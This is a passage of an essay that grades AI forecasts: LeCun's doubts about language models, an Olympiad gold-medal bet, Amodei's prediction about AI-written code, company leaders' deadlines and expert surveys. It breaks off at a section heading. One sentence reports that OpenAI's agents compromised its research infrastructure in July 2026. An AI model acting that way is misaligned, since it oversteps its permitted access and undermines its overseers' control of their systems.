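One reason to doubt that models could repair their errors was that an autoregressive model has no hidden state that lasts from one token to the next, as *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* explains. The model reruns the same computation on the text so far and loses any plan it formed along the way. But the text can serve as a memory. In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and can then reread them and change course.

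LeCun may have allowed for this. The notes on his talk include the remark that adding a planner or a chain of thought to a language model "can solve the problem", although it isn't clear whether this was his view or the note-taker's. If such models don't count as autoregressive, people have already moved away from plain autoregressive models for much difficult work, and the prediction came partly true well before its deadline. But LeCun still seems to count them as autoregressive. In 2026, according to Gamble in *AI for the Real World*, he called chain of thought "a very, very inefficient way of coercing" autoregressive systems towards reasoning. By that definition, the prediction is on course to fail in about 17 months.

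At Davos in January 2025, LeCun predicted that a new kind of AI architecture would emerge "within the next three to five years", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. This moved his latest date from May 2028 to January 2030. The prediction was also weaker, because it required only that a successor would appear, not that everyone would have switched to it by then. He also said language models lacked four abilities: understanding the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and complex planning.

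| LeCun's prediction | How to read it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2022: a model trained on text will never learn what happens on a pushed table | As stated | False within about a year |
| 2022: a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence | As stated | Hard to test, since leading models also learn from images |
| May 2023: nobody sensible will use autoregressive models in five years | Models with chain of thought count as autoregressive | Due in May 2028, on course to be false |
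| The same | Models with chain of thought don't count | Partly true already |
| January 2025: a new architecture will emerge in three to five years | As stated | Due between January 2028 and January 2030 |

Usama Fayyad, who runs an AI institute at Northeastern, was more careful than LeCun. He told Northeastern Global News, in *Will large language models survive the coming AI innovation?*, that some researchers might find language models boring in five years, once better tools had emerged. Researchers could lose interest in the models while everyone else kept using them.

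### The Olympiad bet

The clearest test of LeCun's doubts about reasoning came in July 2025, six months after Davos, at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). In this annual contest, school students write proofs for six hard problems over two sessions of four and a half hours. An experimental OpenAI language model reached the gold medal standard under the same conditions, with no tools or internet access. Alexander Wei, an OpenAI researcher, announced the result in a statement that Willison quotes in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. Google also announced a gold-level result.

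In 2021 Wei forecast that the best score on MATH, a benchmark of school competition problems, would be 30% in July 2025, and he thought other forecasters were too optimistic. The leading models passed 90% well before that date.

Two people had put probabilities on an Olympiad gold medal years earlier, which makes their forecasts easier to score. Paul Christiano had worked at OpenAI and helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback. Eliezer Yudkowsky is a writer and theorist of AI risk who doesn't build deep learning systems. They argued about the Olympiad in November 2021, and a few months later Christiano recorded the odds in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at an Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would be able to win gold by the end of 2025. AI experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament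 later gave about the same chance as Christiano.

| Forecaster | Chance of gold | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 8% | 0.846 | 2.53 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.706 | 1.83 |

Christiano and Yudkowsky both scored much worse than someone who said 50% would have. Yudkowsky gave a gold medal twice the probability that Christiano did, so his log score was better by 0.69. Christiano had calculated in advance that a gold medal would give Yudkowsky one bit of credit, enough to make his views count twice as much as Christiano's if the two had started equal, while no gold medal would give Christiano about an eighth of a bit. He warned against making too much of the result, since neither man had thought about the question for long.

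Christiano expected the hardest Olympiad problems to be very difficult for machines, particularly those that need an improvised idea. He gave an AI only a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem at any of the four contests. He thought gold was more likely because an AI could get lucky. Some years have several problems that suit a computer, such as geometry and certain inequalities, and an AI would have four chances to get an easy set of problems. He therefore raised his estimate for gold to 8%.

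The 4% forecast turned out well. In 2025, OpenAI's and Google's models solved the same five problems and failed on the sixth. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) rates that problem as much harder than anything AI had solved before. In 2024, Google's AlphaProof solved problem 6, usually the hardest, but this didn't count under Christiano's definition, which used problem 3 instead if it was in combinatorics and problem 6 was in algebra. That was the case in 2024, and AlphaProof didn't solve problem 3.

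Luck also helped in the way Christiano had expected. Epoch AI judges that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve. He was wrong about how soon AI would be able to solve most ordinary Olympiad problems. He had admitted that there was almost no trend to extrapolate, because few people had invested in AI for proving theorems. A trend in theorem proving might not have helped him predict the 2025 success anyway, since Wei credited general methods rather than techniques designed for one task.

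A commenter on Christiano's post, who had won a silver medal at the Olympiad and served on the jury of a similar contest, better understood the gap between winning gold and solving the hardest problem. The commenter argued that a program that could solve geometry would need only the easiest combinatorics problem and one more in algebra or number theory for a chance at gold. It could win gold without coming close to solving the hardest problem. Knowing the task that AI was about to attempt helped here, as it did for the economists who looked into radiologists' work. But the commenter gave no overall probability of gold, so we can't add a third row to the table.

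Forecasters also disagreed about what insiders believed, and nobody checked at the time. Another commenter thought that most people working in deep learning would give an estimate above 16%. Christiano guessed that most academics in AI would agree with him.

Christiano wrote in 2022 that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) from 25% to perhaps 40%. Epoch AI thought that the result revealed little about progress. These judgements are compatible because they start from different dates, and much of the surprise had already happened before the 2025 contest. Just before that contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* noted that AlphaProof had solved four of six problems the year before, and that general-purpose models could solve two of six in a similar American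 contest.

### Does passing a test refute a sceptic?

LeCun doesn't accept that successes like these refute his view. He said at Davos in January 2026 that AI systems can pass the bar exam and write code, but "they don’t really deal with the real world" (Fortune, 2026). He pointed to the lack of household robots and of level-five self-driving cars, which could drive anywhere a person could. In Paris later that year, he said that no machine could match a ten-year-old, or even a house cat.

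LeCun was already using the cat as his standard in the 2022 interview, so this isn't just an excuse invented after the results came in. He said then that the best AI systems had less common sense than a cat, which has about 800 million neurons. Machines still haven't passed that test, but his test for cars has become harder. In 2022 he said that we didn't have self-driving cars, but in 2026 he specified level-five ones. Meanwhile, driverless taxis have begun carrying passengers in several cities, though only within limited areas. LeCun also has a commercial interest in the argument. He left Meta in November 2025 and reportedly raised $1 billion for AMI Labs, which is developing an alternative to language models.

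LeCun himself chose the example of the pushed table to show that text lacked the necessary information. He predicted that a model trained on text would never learn what happens to an object on the table. A model that answers this question correctly may still be unable to steady a real cup, and his broader view that machines lack physical common sense could still be right, but this argument for it has failed.

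It is harder to tell whether the Olympiad medal counts against LeCun. In 2026 he defined intelligence as the ability "to solve new problems you’ve not been trained to solve". Solving the contest's problems seems to meet this definition, because they are new each year. But they belong to familiar types, and the models had presumably trained on many old ones. The answer depends on how new a problem has to be, which LeCun hasn't specified.

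In 2019 François Chollet, a deep learning researcher, published ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers should be of little use. When an interviewer asked LeCun about ARC in 2022, he said that it was "outside of my radar screen". In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on the first version, using a very large amount of computing power. Chollet called this an important advance but denied that o3 was AGI, since it still failed some puzzles that people find easy. He has since helped to produce harder versions and has shortened his estimate of the time left until AGI.

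Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, published examples of simple questions that such models got wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* put the same questions to a newer version of GPT-3, along with some similar ones in case OpenAI had trained it on Marcus's examples. The newer version got four clearly right out of six that the original GPT-3 had failed. Marcus replied in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* that OpenAI had never given him and his co-author proper access to the model. That is a fair complaint, but the rerun still shows that a wrong answer from one model is weak evidence of a permanent limit, unless there is also a reason why more training wouldn't help.

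Some sceptics decide they were wrong without any formal test. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Carlini admits that he was "very wrong" about language models five years earlier, and that he kept doubting them even after several groundbreaking releases. When a model with 540 billion parameters explained jokes, he thought it was cute and waited for something useful. Ten years earlier, Karpathy had used understanding a joke as his example of how far AI had to go. Carlini changed his mind when the models became useful in his own work.

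In 2025 Karpathy was again more cautious than many of his colleagues. On the Dwarkesh Podcast he argued that this would be the decade of AI agents, not the year. If he meant only that agents wouldn't be a finished technology by the end of 2025, he was right, because they have improved a great deal since then. If he meant that they would need about ten years to become as capable as a good employee, his forecast can't be confirmed until the mid-2030s, but it would be proved wrong if agents reached that level much sooner.

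## How accurate have the heads of AI companies been?

Karpathy expected a decade of work on agents, while the heads of AI companies predicted large changes within months. Many of their deadlines have passed. Dario Amodei's prediction about computer code is probably the most disputed, because people who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether it came true.

### AI writing 90% of the code

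On March 10, 2025, an interviewer at the Council on Foreign Relations asked Amodei how AI would affect jobs. He thought that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it (transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). The first deadline fell between June and September 2025, and the second in March 2026.

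Amodei also said that programmers would still decide what a program was for, fit it together with other code and judge whether the design was secure. As long as such tasks remained, he expected AI to make programmers more productive. He thought AI would eventually take over these tasks too, but he gave no date. He did not predict that 90% of programmers would lose their jobs within six months, though many people understood him that way.

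It was still a bold forecast, because extending the existing trend by a few months would not have given 90%. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report from Anthropic, states that the company's model Claude wrote only a low single-digit percentage of its merged code (code that engineers accept into the shared codebase) before February 2025.

Amodei never specified whose code he meant. If he meant all code worldwide, he was wrong by a wide margin. In September 2025 The Information, a technology news site, asked Claude to grade the prediction, and Claude gave it an F. Claude estimated from industry surveys that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20% to 25% of the code that went into production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but other figures are similar. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) cites a study in *Science* which found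 that AI wrote about 29% of American programmers' Python functions on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. In April 2025, Microsoft's head put the share at his own company at about 30%.

The worldwide version may have come true since then, for a reason that Amodei didn't mention. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), a blog post written a year after the prediction, suggests that AI might by then have been generating 90% of new lines of code, because people were using it to build programs that nobody would otherwise have written. GitHub's traffic is consistent with this. Programmers and their agents saved about one billion changes to the site in 2025, and by mid-2026 they were saving 275 million a week, about 14 times the 2025 rate. If people were still making as many changes as in 2025 and AI was making all the others, AI would be making about 93% of the changes. But one change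 can be a single line or thousands, and the totals don't distinguish changes made by people from those made by AI.

If Amodei meant code at Anthropic, there is better evidence, though nearly all of it comes from the company. In October 2025, seven months after the prediction, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, which drew on public statements and private conversations with Anthropic staff. It concluded that AI wrote about 50% of merged code and that only a minority of teams had reached 90%.

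In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs the coding agent Claude Code at Anthropic, said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. A spokesperson put the share at 70% to 90%. By May the measured share of merged code written by AI was over 80%. Anthropic considers this conservative, because its tracking misses some of Claude's code and the remainder includes files that other software generated. The company probably passed 90% in 2026, but the published figures don't show which month.

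Counting all useful code, including scripts run once and deleted, makes the forecast look better. Redwood thought AI's share of this larger total was probably closer to 90% than 50% by October 2025. Anthropic's leaders were including scripts and experimental code when they publicly claimed 90%, according to a footnote in the company's 2026 report. But few people would have understood "the code" that way in March 2025.

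### Lines of code and useful work

The share of lines is also a poor measure of how much work AI is doing. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of it, Claude's part was 6.4 times what the engineer merged per day in 2024. Even if Claude had replaced everything that engineers used to write, about 84% of its code would be additional. Some of the additional code is valuable. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one type of error by a factor of a thousand. The supervising engineer thought the fixes would have taken a person four years. Other additions do things that weren't worth an engineer's time before.

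Suppose AI does a share w of the work at no cost in people's time, and people do the rest at their old pace. Then

speed-up = 1 / (1 − w)

If AI did 90% of the work, the whole job would go ten times as fast. But in early 2026 Amodei estimated a far smaller speed-up. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that coding models gave a total speed-up of perhaps 15% to 20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. By the same arithmetic, that corresponds to AI doing 13% to 17% of the work. He seems to have meant the company's overall progress, so AI's share of programming alone was probably higher.

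Anthropic's researchers gave a much larger number. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of them, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI, which corresponds to AI doing 75% of the work. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, since developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. In September 2026 the company reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). These figures measure different things, but all are well below 90%.

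Amodei's forecast was a range, so the delay ratios in the table use its midpoint, 4.5 months. Using six months instead would reduce each ratio by a quarter.

| What "90% of the code" could mean | At the six-month deadline | When AI reached 90% | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All new code worldwide | False | Perhaps between March and June 2026, but unproven | 2.7 to 3.3, if so |
| Merged code at Anthropic | False | January 2026 at the earliest, perhaps May or later | 2.3 to 3.1, or more |
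| All useful code at Anthropic, including one-off scripts | Uncertain | About October 2025 | About 1.6 |
| Useful work in software development | False | Not yet | At least 4.6 |

Unless he meant useful work, this was a fairly ordinary prediction for the head of an AI company by Todd's rule of thumb, which gives a ratio of 1 to 3.

Amodei's twelve-month prediction is harder to get wrong because he said only that we "may be" in such a world. If we treat it as a firm forecast about Anthropic, it had come true for some engineers by March 2026 but not for the whole company. Cherny had stopped writing code by hand months earlier. *Anthropic 平台工程团队全面采用 Claude 编码* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, says that Katelyn Lesse, Anthropic's head of platform engineering, said in October 2026 that Claude wrote all of her team's code. Her engineers still design the systems and check the results.

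Redwood also guessed that Amodei had in mind a probability of about 65% that AI would be writing 90% of code within six months. With that number, and counting only merged code, his Brier score is 0.42 and his log score is 1.05. A forecast of 50% would have done better on both. A forecast of 30% would have beaten his log score by one bit, because it would have given the actual outcome a probability of 70% rather than 35%.

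Amodei later described the prediction as more accurate than the evidence supported. In September 2025 he said Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. In October he said the prediction was "absolutely true" within the company, then, when his interviewer checked, that it was true on many teams but "not uniformly". This troubled Redwood more than the missed date did, because Anthropic benefits commercially when people believe AI is progressing quickly, and it also asks the public to trust its warnings.

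By early 2026 Amodei was calling the share of lines of code written by AI "a very weak criterion". He listed progressively harder ones: AI writes all the code, does 90% of a software engineer's tasks from start to finish, does all the tasks engineers have today, and reduces the demand for engineers by 90%. These distinctions are sensible, and would have prevented much of the argument if he had made them in March 2025.

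### Other deadlines that have passed

The next table lists other well-known predictions by company leaders, most of which were for dates that have now passed. Of the four speakers, only Amodei trained as a researcher. He worked at Google Brain and then led research at OpenAI, where he helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg are entrepreneurs who employ researchers.

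| Speaker | Researcher by training? | Prediction | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2023 | Yes | An hour's conversation with AI will be hard to tell from one with a well-educated person | 2026 | True |
| Musk, March 2024 | No | AI will "probably be smarter than any single human" | End of 2025 | False |
| Altman, January 2025 | No | The first agents may "join the workforce" and materially change companies' output | End of 2025 | True of a few companies, false of most |
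| Zuckerberg, January 2025 | No | Meta and its rivals will probably have AI that works as a mid-level engineer | End of 2025 | True for writing code, false for the whole job |
| Altman, June 2025 | No | Systems that can find novel insights will likely arrive | 2026 | True |
| Altman for OpenAI, October 2025 | No | An intern-level AI research assistant is "plausible" | September 2026 | True by OpenAI's definition |
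| Amodei, January 2026 | Yes | AI may do most or all of software engineering from start to finish in six to 12 months | July 2026 to January 2027 | "Most" is arguable, "all" is false so far |
| Amodei, May 2025 | Yes | AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs | May 2030 | Not yet due |

As with any list of famous predictions, the proportion that came true means little. jessicata, a blogger who grades AI predictions every year, found that those about 2025 mostly overestimated progress, but warned that people who expect impressive results are more likely to make notable short-term predictions. The table also can't show whether scientific training helps, because only one of the four speakers is a researcher and all four can ask their own staff.

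Musk's prediction for 2025 was the clearest failure. Because systems already beat every human at some tasks, jessicata graded it "mostly false" rather than false, but Musk had compared AI with the smartest person, not with the best person at each task. The delay ratio is at least 1.5 and rising. In 2025 he predicted AI "smarter than any human at anything" that year or, failing that, "next year for sure". This definition leaves less room for argument, and the prediction is almost certain to fail on December 31, 2026, because OpenAI's agents still can't do much of the work its researchers give them.

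Altman made his prediction about the workforce on his blog. Some agents were clearly doing paid work by the end of 2025, since Claude was writing about half of Anthropic's merged code. Altman also wrote that agents may materially change the output of companies, but Amodei thought that even at AI companies the speed-up in mid-2025 was about 5%, too small to notice. Altman's prediction, like Amodei's twelve-month prediction, included the word "may", so strictly no outcome could have proved it wrong.

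Zuckerberg spoke of a mid-level engineer on Joe Rogan's podcast. Anthropic's 2026 report distinguishes junior engineers, who fix a specified fault, from more experienced staff, who receive a goal and have to work out the method. On Anthropic's most open-ended coding tasks, Claude succeeded without correction 76% of the time in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier. The earlier rate isn't good enough for a mid-level engineer. If the May 2026 rate is good enough, the delay ratio is about 1.3. However, another Claude model judged which sessions had succeeded, and an engineer's job includes more than coding sessions.

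Zuckerberg's prediction in April 2025 was easier to measure. He said that within 12 to 18 months AI would write most of the code for Meta's work on coding agents. The 18 months ended in October 2026. Anthropic's figures make it plausible that he was right, but scoring the prediction would require a figure from Meta for those projects.

The prediction about novel insights was, if anything, too cautious. In *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025), OpenAI expected AI to make only "very small discoveries" in 2026. The same month, it published case studies in which GPT-5 had already contributed new scientific results under expert supervision. OpenAI chose those examples because they succeeded, so they don't show how often GPT-5 could do this, but one genuine case is enough to show that it could. In 2026 OpenAI announced results on long-standing open problems in geometry, cryptography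 and computational complexity, which are more than very small discoveries.

The deadline for the forecast about software engineering that Amodei made at Davos in January 2026 is a few weeks away. Within weeks of making it, he gave a later date, telling Patel that he expected AI to do coding from start to finish in "one or two years", which means early 2027 to early 2028. Anthropic's own success rates support the claim that AI can do "most" coding tasks inside the company, but not "all" of them, and Lesse's engineers still design and verify.

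### When a forecast is also a plan

Altman announced the goal of building an automated research intern in a livestream in October 2025. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, he said the intern was "plausible" by September 2026 and described this goal and a more ambitious one for March 2028 as the "core thrust of our research program". He also warned that "we may totally fail at this goal", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

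On September 6, 2026, OpenAI said it had met its goal of building an automated research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The delay ratio is about 1, the best of any dated prediction in this group. But as Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out, OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the assessment.

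According to OpenAI's figures, by mid-August agents were working 3.1 days for every day of human work in its research organisation, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day. These figures don't measure the quality of the work. Success rates are better evidence of that, and they rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

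OpenAI published a follow-up in November. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the time at writing inference code, which runs a finished model for its users. OpenAI's definition of an intern isn't unreasonable, since human interns need direction too. But if "intern" means someone who can usually complete several days' work assigned by a researcher, these results fall well short.

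A company leader predicting the company's own work can influence the outcome in ways an ordinary forecaster cannot. The leader can move people and computing power to the project, decide when to release the result and, if the prediction was vague, decide what counts as success. A correct prediction of this kind shows that the leader carries out plans, and perhaps knows the company well, but it is little evidence of skill at forecasting events the leader doesn't control.

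AI companies can also choose to slow down, which affects whether their predictions come true. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. Reinforcement learning is training in which a model tries things and receives rewards for success. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that on the weekend when OpenAI announced the intern, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily. If they did, OpenAI could miss its 2028 goal without having misjudged the technology.

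This control makes failed predictions more informative than successful ones. Anthropic could tell its engineers to use Claude, give them unlimited access and improve the product wherever they complained. Redwood notes that staff may use AI even where it saves no time, to test the product and learn to work with it, which raises the share of lines written by AI. Amodei's prediction could come true more easily at Anthropic than anywhere else, yet after seven months AI had written only about half of the code merged there.

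A correct prediction can still be informative if the company can't choose who judges it. Redwood asks company leaders to predict which engineering tasks agents will do alone over the next three to 12 months, and how much agents will speed up engineers, with criteria fixed in advance. It suggests publishing the results in a system card, the technical document that accompanies a new model, because companies check system cards more carefully than interview remarks. Redwood also praises leaders for making checkable predictions, since leaders who are only ridiculed for them will go back to being vague.

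### Capabilities, adoption and jobs

Company leaders have done better at predicting what their systems would do than at predicting how soon other people would rely on them. In 2023 Amodei told Patel that within three years it would be hard to tell an AI from a generally well-educated person over an hour's conversation. In 2026 Patel agreed that Amodei had been right but felt unsatisfied, because he had expected such a system to automate large parts of white-collar work, and it had not.

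There are exceptions. Musk's prediction about capability was badly wrong, partly because it required AI to surpass people at everything. Within Anthropic, adoption was fast, and the share of merged code written by AI rose from a few per cent to over 80% in about 15 months. The gap is largest when a prediction depends on people outside the company.

Amodei attributes the gap to the time large organisations take to change. He told Patel that individual developers and start-ups adopt a coding agent many months before a big food company does. At the big company, lawyers and security staff must approve it, managers must justify the cost, and someone has to introduce it to thousands of developers. Patel objected that an AI can read a company's files in minutes and that companies go to far more trouble to hire people, so slow adoption may mean that the AI can't yet do the job. Both explanations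 can be true of the same company, and a low adoption figure doesn't show how much each contributes.

Amodei's spending decisions suggest that he is less sure about adoption than about the technology. Anthropic's revenue had grown roughly tenfold a year, from about $100 million in 2023 to $9–10 billion in 2025. At that rate, it would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027. He refused to buy computing power on that assumption because being wrong by a single year could bankrupt the company. He therefore allowed for a delay that his public forecasts about code had not included.

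Predictions of job losses come true only if AI gains the capability, employers adopt it, and they use the savings to cut jobs rather than to do more work. Radiologists kept their jobs partly because demand for scans grew. According to Dominguez (2026), in *The Agent Workforce Kit*, Amodei told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Because he said "could", the forecast will be hard to prove false even in 2030.

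His own company provides some early evidence. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August 2026, agents working interactively with employees worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. Dominguez notes that those agents spend 80% of a session idle, waiting for a person to answer. Wilmers and colleagues identify human attention as the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write.

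Junior employees' share of technical hires at Anthropic fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, and their share of all technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. In April 2026 about a third of the company's machine learning managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. These figures appear in 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese summary of the study. They seem to support Amodei, but the company also tripled in size in a year. A fall from 21% to 14% would mean fewer junior technical staff at a company whose technical workforce stayed the same size or grew by less than half. If Anthropic's technical workforce tripled along with the company, it now employs twice as many junior technical staff as before.

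## What have surveys of AI researchers got right and wrong?

Surveys avoid the worst problem with lists of famous predictions, which is selection bias. Company leaders choose what to predict and when, but researchers answering a survey have less choice because the organisers write the questions and count every answer, however unremarkable. The longest-running survey is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. It has asked about many of the same milestones since 2016, so we can now compare some of the answers with what happened.

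### Who answered

AI Impacts has run the survey four times, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in October 2023 and 1,580 in December 2024. It published the results of the last survey in 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. For the first two surveys, AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. In 2023 it added four more publication venues, which had no notable effect on opinions, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

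Most researchers invited to these surveys don't reply. A commenter in a forum discussion, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, puts the 2023 response rate at 15%, which implies about 18,500 invitations. People who expect a lot from AI may be more willing to fill in a questionnaire about it, a concern also raised in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), though the commenter didn't think the low response rate seriously undermined the results. In 2023, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected human-level AI 11 years earlier than the rest did, so a different mix of respondents would have produced a different date. The journal version of the 2023 paper, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, includes checks for participation bias. Such checks can show whether some groups replied more often than others, but not what non-respondents would have predicted.

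### How the answers become a date

The survey's central question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts tells respondents to think about what is feasible, not what people will adopt, and to assume science continues without major disruption.

Half the respondents give the number of years until HLMI has a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. This is the fixed-probabilities wording. The other half get the fixed-years wording and give the probability that HLMI will be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. Either way, each person supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve, the gamma distribution, to each person's three points and averaged the curves:

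F(t) = (1/n) × Σ Fᵢ(t)

Here n is the number of respondents and Fᵢ(t) is the probability, on respondent i's curve, that the event has happened by year t. The published date is the year in which the average, F(t), reaches 50%. That year may be one that no respondent named.

Averaging the years themselves wouldn't work, because a few people give enormous numbers. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 how long it would take for the full automation of labour to have a 50% chance, the median answer was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000, according to Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*. Fitting the curves causes some distortion too. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three points. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. But Adamczewski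 found that more flexible curves hardly changed the overall result. The wording of the question changed it far more:

| Question in the 2023 survey | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| HLMI, fixed probabilities | About 2040 |
| HLMI, fixed years | About 2057 |
| HLMI, both wordings combined | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour, both wordings combined | 2116 |
| HLMI and full automation pooled, by Adamczewski's method | 2073 |

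Full automation of labour means that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Since an occupation consists of tasks, machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the median respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance within 40 years and full automation only a 10% chance within 50. Grace and colleagues don't know why. Respondents asked about full automation had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about real jobs may have reminded them of duties that are easy to forget when thinking about "tasks", as Hinton forgot what radiologists do besides reading scans. Some may also have pictured employers replacing their workers, despite the instruction to ignore adoption.

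The survey could therefore support several dates, and 2047 is among the earliest. Adamczewski found that people have reported it far more widely than 2116. He recommends giving a range instead of a single date, and his pooled curve gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

### How the 2016 forecasts turned out

None of those dates has arrived, so the best evidence of accuracy comes from narrower questions. In 2016 AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks, such as folding laundry, winning at poker and transcribing speech. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could achieve it in less than a year if it chose to.

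Levermore (2023) scored these forecasts about six and a half years after the survey. He used the median answers to the fixed-probabilities questions to find the chance that each task would be feasible within 5.5 years. He rounded down, so if the median researcher had given a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten, he used 10%. He then allowed laboratories one more year to carry out the task, and counted only public results.

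| Chance that the median researcher gave | Tasks | Done by February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10–49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50–89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 1 |

The researchers judged the overall pace well. Ten tasks were done, and Levermore estimates that they had expected about nine. Their Brier score was 0.21. Levermore calculated that it would have been 0.26 or 0.27 (he gives both figures) if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every task 1.5 times sooner. Smaller shifts also made the score worse.

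For comparison, a forecaster who gives every task a 50% chance scores 0.25, and one who picks probabilities at random scores 0.33. Both are easy to beat. A harder benchmark uses only the researchers' estimate of the total, nine tasks out of 32, and gives every task the same 28% chance. That would have scored 0.216. The researchers' own score, calculated from Levermore's list to three decimal places, was about 0.213, so their opinions about which tasks would come first improved their score very little.

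Levermore found some sign that the researchers knew the order. When he randomly swapped the forecasts among the tasks, the score rose to 0.31. But he did this only once, and by chance got a higher score than the average over all possible swaps, which is about 0.27.

The researchers got the order wrong because they expected too little of AI that handles language and code and too much of AI that plays games or controls robots. By February 2023, AI had achieved six tasks to which the median researcher had given a chance that Levermore rounded to 10%: making a video from a photograph, transcribing speech, writing simple Python code, two kinds of question answering, and explaining how a program plays a game. It had not achieved four tasks that had been given at least an even chance: folding laundry and playing StarCraft, Angry Birds, and Atari games after 20 minutes of training. These errors cancelled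 out in the total. An article in the magazine *Asterisk* called the 2016 forecasts about right, which is fair for the total, but the survey would have misled anyone who used it to choose which part of the field to work or invest in.

Levermore warns that his rulings are partly subjective. He was 90% confident that the true number of completed tasks was between seven and 15, and the researchers would look too cautious if it was 15. Only eight tasks had a chance of 50% or more, which is too few to judge calibration well. Several of the six surprises probably came from the same advance in language models, so they aren't all independent mistakes. The score is almost the same, at 0.22, if one draws a straight line between the stated points instead of rounding down, which Levermore thought was unfair to the researchers.

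Counting only public achievements can also make a correct forecast look wrong. Researchers gave a 50% chance that AI would reach the Angry Birds milestone by 2020 and a 90% chance by 2022. This was the worst of the late forecasts, with a delay ratio of at least 1.6 by February 2023. But a leading laboratory has little reason to spend a year on Angry Birds. The researchers may have been right that the milestone was feasible, which is what they were asked to predict, regardless of whether anyone would pursue it.

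Many more of the 2016 forecasts have now come due. For 28 of the 32 tasks, the median researcher gave at least a 50% chance that the task would be feasible within ten years, by summer 2026. Adding up the chances gives an expected total of about 18 feasible tasks. Ten were feasible by early 2023, so the forecast total would be right if another eight became feasible by summer 2026.

At the ten-year mark, we can also test which wording is more accurate. In 2016, the median researcher gave AI a 50% chance of writing a top-forty song within ten years when asked for a date, but 27.5% when asked for the probability within ten years (the fixed-years wording). Levermore sampled ten such tasks and found that the fixed-years wording gave later forecasts for five, the same for three and earlier ones for two. He couldn't score those answers in 2023 because none was due yet. Grace and colleagues, who find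 a more consistent tendency for the fixed-years wording to give later forecasts, don't know which wording is more accurate and have given the two equal weight.

### Code and other early arrivals

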